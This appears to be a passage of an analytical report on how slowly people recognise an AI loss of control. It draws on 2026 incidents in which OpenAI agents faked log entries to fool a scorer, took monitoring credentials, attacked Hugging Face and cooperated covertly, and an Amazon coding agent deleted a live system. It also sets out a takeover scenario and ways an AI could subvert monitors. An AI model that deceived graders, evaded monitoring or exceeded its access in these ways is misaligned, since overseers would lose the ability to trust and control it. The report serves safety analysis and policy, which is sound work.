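An AI can have a reason to hide things without being malicious. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, points out that a system that aims for a good evaluation, finds a shortcut and expects someone to grade it can conceal the shortcut to reach its objective. The log entries that some of OpenAI's agents faked in July 2026 targeted an automated scorer, but human investigators would read the same logs.

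Most suspicious signs also have an innocent explanation, such as a bug or a misconfigured test. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company suspects that this came from training its models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, but is uncertain. That may well be right, but an agent with a hidden aim could write the same scripts, so they are weak evidence of whether this agent had one.

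Thoughtful people gave innocent explanations for the summer's events. Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the Indian government's policy institute, calls them a "specification failure" in The Tribune's *OpenAI agents not proof AI is 'out of control', need stronger guardrails*. She argues that developers rewarded the models for passing the test by any route, and the models did so. The economist Daron Acemoglu similarly blames training that optimises narrow measures such as user approval and test scores in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026). He sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape control. Both explanations fit most of what investigators found, but they would sound just as reasonable the first time they were wrong.

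AI companies also have no earlier case of a model taking over its developer to compare with, whereas Taiwanese officials who heard about pneumonia in Wuhan remembered SARS. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) gives the example of the French Academy of Sciences, which in the late eighteenth century confidently denied that stones fell from the sky until the evidence became undeniable. Without a base rate, officials can start from almost any prior, and an official whose prior is low enough can explain away a long run of signals.

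Pausing the model that earns a company's revenue would also be expensive, whereas pausing a test in June would have cost OpenAI very little. Tondapu's *Is AI slipping beyond human control?* cites a PwC estimate that data centre investment will reach roughly $800 billion in 2026. Developers raised much of their money on the promise of artificial general intelligence, and The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* argues that a lab that does not keep scaling up therefore looks imprudent. If General Short's worry about his training schedule could shape what he believed about air raids, sums this large could shape a company's beliefs about risk much more.

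Finally, the warning may depend on AI. Developers already use models to monitor other models, because there is too much text for people to read, and METR's investigators relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. The New Indian Express reports that agents that gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters in July also obtained the credentials of the security monitoring tool. An AI that controlled the monitor could delete evidence, or attach a reassuring conclusion to accurate facts, as Golikov did for Stalin. It might not need to do either, because people may not be checking closely. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study based on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI, found that as agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done.

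All this would suit the kind of deception Whaley saw in Barbarossa, in which one convincing story makes the victim certain of something false. With an AI, the story could be that the model is cheating on its tests again.

### Whether a clear warning would come again

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who read the agents' records at OpenAI, published her personal conclusions in the same week as the investigators' report. She had expected a few agents to have broken out separately, and the scale of their cooperation surprised her. The team had access to the records and was there to find out what the agents had been doing, but it discovered the faked log entries only on its second-to-last day.

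She writes that the agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky". She thinks they could easily have been sneakier if they had tried to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. Future agents could hide their actions better and companies could play down what they find, so she is not sure that people will get such a clear warning shot again before it is too late.

Cotra also describes a possible takeover in which agents would first set up a lasting hidden operation inside the company that built them. They would recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the security and monitoring systems. The company would meanwhile hand over more of its work to the same models, until the hidden group controlled the development of its own successors. By then governments and armies might depend on these systems too. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within about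 six months, but this is not a prediction that they will take it or that a takeover will follow on that schedule.

Her point about concealment is more convincing than her timetable. The agents already had some of the concealment techniques and used them on a scorer, so using them on a person would be a small step. But her scenario also needs agents whose aims outlast their task, and OpenAI's agents mostly aimed to pass a test. She writes that the incident "feels like" more than half the distance from the test-cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover, but nobody has a way to measure that distance.

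A year before the incident, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, published *Will there be warning shots?* on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think clear warnings are unlikely because danger does not grow in visible proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence, they say, does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Each new sign is only slightly worse than the last, so people are already used to something like it.

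They also argue that a disaster clear enough to alarm people would almost certainly come from a weaker AI. An AI that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake and let people shut it down, and a superintelligence would give no warning. People might learn the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist built a bioweapon with AI help, for example, AI developers might ask for permission to rush ahead and build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

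They also do not expect a large shock to make governments act sensibly. They note that researchers still debate whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak, and that the possibility did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the 11 September attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a warning shot helps only people who have prepared to use it.

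The events of 2026 partly bear them out. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. By mid-September the reaction was no longer the "collective shrug" they had described. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot for the world, and the heads of several companies were asking for slower development. Jasmine Sun, a writer interviewed for ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, thinks the incident merged with existing public anger about data centres. That fits their view that a shock works only where people are ready for it.

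Their comparison with engineering fits less well. They contrast AI companies with NASA, which traced the Apollo 1 fire to its probable cause and built a safer spacecraft, and say nobody can analyze an AI that way. Investigators did establish fairly well why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly by reading the agents' written reasoning. But if agents learn to reason covertly, as some safety researchers expect, that method will stop working.

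### Evidence that never arrives

The strongest objection to calling recognition the slowest step is that an AI good at hiding its moves might leave no evidence for anyone to accept. The failure would then be in gathering evidence, and more open-minded managers would make no difference. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, thinks that people cannot contain what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

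*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and it treats a failure in each part as a separate problem. Sensing can fail because instruments are distorted or too coarse, indicators lag behind events, or sensors stop working. Deciding can fail through paralysis or rigidity, and intervening through bad timing. Repairing one part does not repair another.

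Whether recognition would be the slowest step depends on how well the AI hides. OpenAI's agents hid badly, and the company still took 54 days to accept the threat. If an AI hid perfectly, recognition would be irrelevant. Recognition is most plausibly the slowest step when an AI leaves a few odd traces, each easy to explain away. Hitler and Sadat likewise relied on false explanations for armies they could not hide.

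Detection might get easier as the AI does more. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect and verify than small ones. That is probably true but not very comforting, because recognition may come only once the damage has begun, as it did for most people in Hawaii when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor at 7:55 a.m.

### Agreeing about the danger without slowing down

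The 2026 calls to slow AI seem to show that recognition is not enough. The Tribune reported on 14 September that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed a slowdown. Two months later, Hindustan Times wrote that AI companies routinely call for a slowdown but never seem to follow through. Tondapu writes that the race is hardly slowing. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, but it did so on its own judgement, not under a common agreement.

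A company can accept the danger and still think it pointless to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10 per cent, even if its staff and computers stayed idle. More probably, both would go to its rivals and progress would speed up. If the most safety-conscious company stopped, it would also lose its influence on governments. The post instead favours a public statement from each company that it will slow down if all its competitors do. Protesters marched on company headquarters to demand this statement, and some chief executives have said something like it informally but have not followed it up.

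In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that governments knew the danger and had a plan to consider, but the Soviet Union rejected the conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. Mistrust was the obstacle, and more evidence about atomic bombs would not have removed it.

Spending is a weaker test of belief here than usual, because a company that believed AI was dangerous might still keep spending, for the reasons Astral Codex Ten gives. Companies that accept a danger in speeches but not in budgets do look like the officials in several earlier cases, and a cynic would say that their chief executives never believed in it. Csernatoni worries that calls to pace AI could become "performative restraint".

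Some parties were clearly not convinced. According to ChinaTalk, President Trump called the affair a conspiracy, and it was unclear whether Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot would slow down. A joint slowdown needs the consent of everyone who could defeat it by carrying on, so it cannot start until the last of them accepts the threat. Slow recognition in one capital can therefore look like slow decision-making across the industry. Nathan Lambert, another ChinaTalk guest, argues that nobody can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace, which would be a practical problem even if everyone accepted the threat.

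The calls concerned the general danger. A developer that caught its own model hiding something would face a simpler choice, because it could stop the model without asking its competitors, much as OpenAI began containing its agents within a day of the July alert. Coordination would become difficult again if the model were already in wide use, or if stopping it would mean losing the market to a rival.

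### When stopping no longer works

A third objection is that the response to a capable enough AI would fail however early it came. Gruetzemacher divides catastrophic loss of control into cases where regaining it is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". No response plan helps with the second kind. In the first, he would attack what the AI needs to keep running, including data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. His most severe class of response is to shut down critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

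Even switching the systems off might not be enough, because an AI that resists could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when people switched the systems back on. Gruetzemacher also thinks some incidents could happen faster than humans can make decisions.

An order to stop can also fail without anyone noticing. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but another agent to which the system had delegated work keeps issuing changes. Although the operator recognised the original problem and responded correctly, they must now also recognise that the order failed.

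This objection is weaker than it seems, because responding can become harder over time. OpenAI's agents were harder to contain on 19 July, when they had administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems, than they had been in June. If a hidden AI spreads while people doubt that it exists, slow recognition makes an easy response difficult and perhaps eventually impossible. Delay makes an epidemic harder to control in much the same way.

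The objection is much stronger if the AI is unstoppable as soon as it exists, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe a superintelligence would be. Recognising a particular AI's deception would then come too late, and the only useful warning would be a strategic one about the whole line of development, given before anyone built the AI.

To avoid human delay, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls. He proposes them for accidents, in which no AI is deliberately resisting, and thinks people could install them now with fairly little political difficulty. A circuit-breaker trips at a set threshold, so nobody has to recognize the threat or decide to act first. Against an AI that hides its moves, though, somebody has to choose a threshold that the AI cannot avoid crossing.

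### The normal-technology objection

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, like electricity or the internet. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species with its own plans. On that view, there is no single hidden opponent, so it makes little sense to ask how long people would take to notice one.

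In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has performed reliably on less important work, so one that misbehaved would fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible resorted to theft, it would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". They consider deception an engineering problem and part of ordinary safety testing. They also argue that defenders can examine the inside of the model, use other AI systems to detect deception and place several layers of protection downstream of it.

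Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because they think the risk may be zero, and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The real chance, if nobody intervened, was either zero or 100 per cent, and further measurement settled it. The chance of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation would settle it in advance.

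Some of the 2026 evidence supports them. The harm was slight and ordinary defences worked. Hugging Face locked the intruders out, and a volunteer refused the malicious code from AISI's agent. The agents were also not unified. Csernatoni notes that some refused to join what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking". But hundreds of others cooperated, and a few planted tripwires to watch for a grader even though they expected this to end their own runs. One of those few wrote, "Sacrifice rational." No human designed that behaviour, and it does not require a single scheming mind.

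Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction of immediate shutdown held up worst of all the parts of their argument. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a test, which is where they expect problems to surface, but the company let the June run continue and soon resumed testing after the July outage. Early failure protects people only if they recognise it as failure, so the normal-technology argument relies on quick recognition more than Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their essay.

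In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They take a position between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which has largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis.

Recognition can also be slow when no AI is hiding its moves. Bollinger and colleagues model two threats. In one, an agent escapes and acquires resources for itself. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and it goes beyond what its operators intended. They consider the second more urgent because current systems already have the abilities it requires. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It decided the best solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. If Kapoor and Narayanan are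 right about AI, people could still be slow to notice failures like this, but the failures would probably be survivable.

### Three windows

Those who expect slow recognition and those who expect slow decisions disagree partly about how long each stage takes relative to the window. OpenAI's 54 days are a reasonable figure for recognition. The figures for deciding vary widely. OpenAI took one day to begin containing its agents, while 222 days passed before the Bush administration's cabinet members met on al-Qaeda.

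The table sets implementation time at zero, which flatters every response, and tries windows of 90, 30 and 3 days.

| Window | 54 days to recognise, 1 to decide (55 in all) | 54 days to recognise, 222 to decide (276 in all) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | In time, with 35 days to spare | 186 days late; decision binds |
| 30 days | 25 days late; recognition binds | 246 days late; neither binds alone |
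| 3 days | 52 days late; recognition binds | 273 days late; neither binds alone |

In the middle column, an instant decision would bring the response forward only to day 54, too late for the two shorter windows, while instant recognition would bring it forward to day 1. In the last column, instant recognition would still leave 222 days of deciding, too long for any window. An instant decision would leave 54 days of recognising, which fits only the 90-day window.

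Recognition is therefore the sole binding constraint only when the window is shorter than the time needed to recognise the threat and at least as long as the time needed to decide. If deciding takes one day, this covers windows of 1 to 53 days. If deciding takes 222 days, no window meets both conditions.

The answer flips at a different point for each window:

- With 90 days, the response is in time as long as the decision takes no more than 36 days. From 37 to 90 days, saving time in either stage would be enough. Above 90 days, decision binds.
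- With 30 days, recognition binds until the decision takes longer than 30 days. After that, both stages have to get faster.
- With 3 days, both stages have to get faster as soon as the decision takes more than 3 days.

A short window makes recognition necessary but not obviously the priority, because it also leaves almost no time to decide. In a window of a few hours, even OpenAI's one-day decision would be too slow, and people would have to choose the response in advance or rely on an automatic one.

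The example also shows why the two sides of the debate draw on different evidence. People who picture a developer stopping its own model are thinking of the first column, and the 46 days between the sighting in May and the intrusion into Hugging Face fall well within the range where recognition is the binding constraint. People who picture an industry-wide slowdown are thinking of something closer to the second column. By OpenAI's disclosure on 18 November, the industry had gone 65 days since mid-September without agreeing on a slowdown. Together with the 54 days of recognition, that makes 119 days, which is too long for the 90-day window, although so far cutting either stage by enough would have brought the total within it.

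These figures are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. The 54 days are counted from the sighting on 26 May, and a 30-day window starting then would have closed on 25 June, two days before the first alert reached on-call staff. Someone who considers the May sighting inadequate evidence would say that adequate evidence came too late and that nobody was slow to believe it. The length of the window is also mostly guesswork, because nobody knows how long a hidden AI would need before people could no longer stop it.

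### Finding out earlier

Several proposals aim to shorten the time before people notice and accept a loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues want to do it from outside the companies, with methods that investigators already use on public information. They list 12 traces that an AI out of control might leave and give priority to three approaches:

- Collecting conversations that users post online and searching them for signs of scheming or deception. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already does this in its Loss of Control Observatory and has recorded hundreds of incidents.
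- Watching for unexpected connections between systems, or for an AI copying itself to new machines.
- Comparing what an AI tells its operators with what it actually does.

The second approach looks for a sign that, like an army's troop build-up, is hard to hide. An agent needs a powerful model for every step of its reasoning, and only a few cloud providers run such models. Bollinger and colleagues judge traffic to those providers to be the most reliable point of detection currently available.

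The researchers acknowledge that a loss of control cannot be detected from public information in real time or with high confidence. The most revealing evidence, such as a company's internal records of what its models do, is private. Agents that run entirely on local machines also leave less evidence that outsiders can see. Nobody has tested the methods on a confirmed loss of control, because the researchers knew of none as of June 2026.

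OpenAI's incidents came to light soon afterwards and provide a rough test. The agents' message board was inside the company's own software store, where no outside observer could have found it. The cloud-traffic method would probably also miss the hidden operation that Cotra fears, because an AI running on its developer's own computers would not need to contact an outside provider. Collecting users' conversations would not have helped, since the agents were not talking to users. That method is also weak against a deceptive AI, because it finds only the models that let their deception show.

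*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how on 26 May the agents on the German wiki began to edit under the name of one of its administrators, with a Cyrillic letter in place of the identical-looking Latin one. Outside researchers reported the takeover only 101 days later. Anyone could have read the posts in the meantime, but few people were watching an abandoned wiki, and someone who came across them might have taken them for spam. The closest indicator on Bollinger and colleagues' list is activity at a pace no human could keep up, which they rate as weak because it is easy to mimic.

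Like Hugging Face, outside observers would probably believe what they found sooner than the developers did. But observers with only a few public traces could not easily rule out innocent explanations, and the company might dismiss their warning with some authority because it could see its own records.

Reporting rules would give outsiders more information. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, points out that OpenAI was not obliged to publish as much detail as it did. Two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. It would also create an emergency power to shut systems down. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, calls it a real attempt but worries that it gives enforcement to a single official in the Commerce Department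 and permanently overrides the states. If that official were not interested, nobody else could enforce it.

The proposal that best fits the 2026 failures is to put independent evaluators inside the companies. Amodei and Altman support it, and The Tribune reports that Microsoft's chief executive has indicated support too. Such evaluators could read private records that outside observers cannot, and would have less reason to prefer the comfortable explanation. Current practice is far from this. According to The New Indian Express, METR's team had six days on site and no access to the model, and AISI's time for testing models before release has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. An evaluator in the building on 27 June would still have had to persuade the on-call staff, unless OpenAI had also given the evaluator the power to stop the run.
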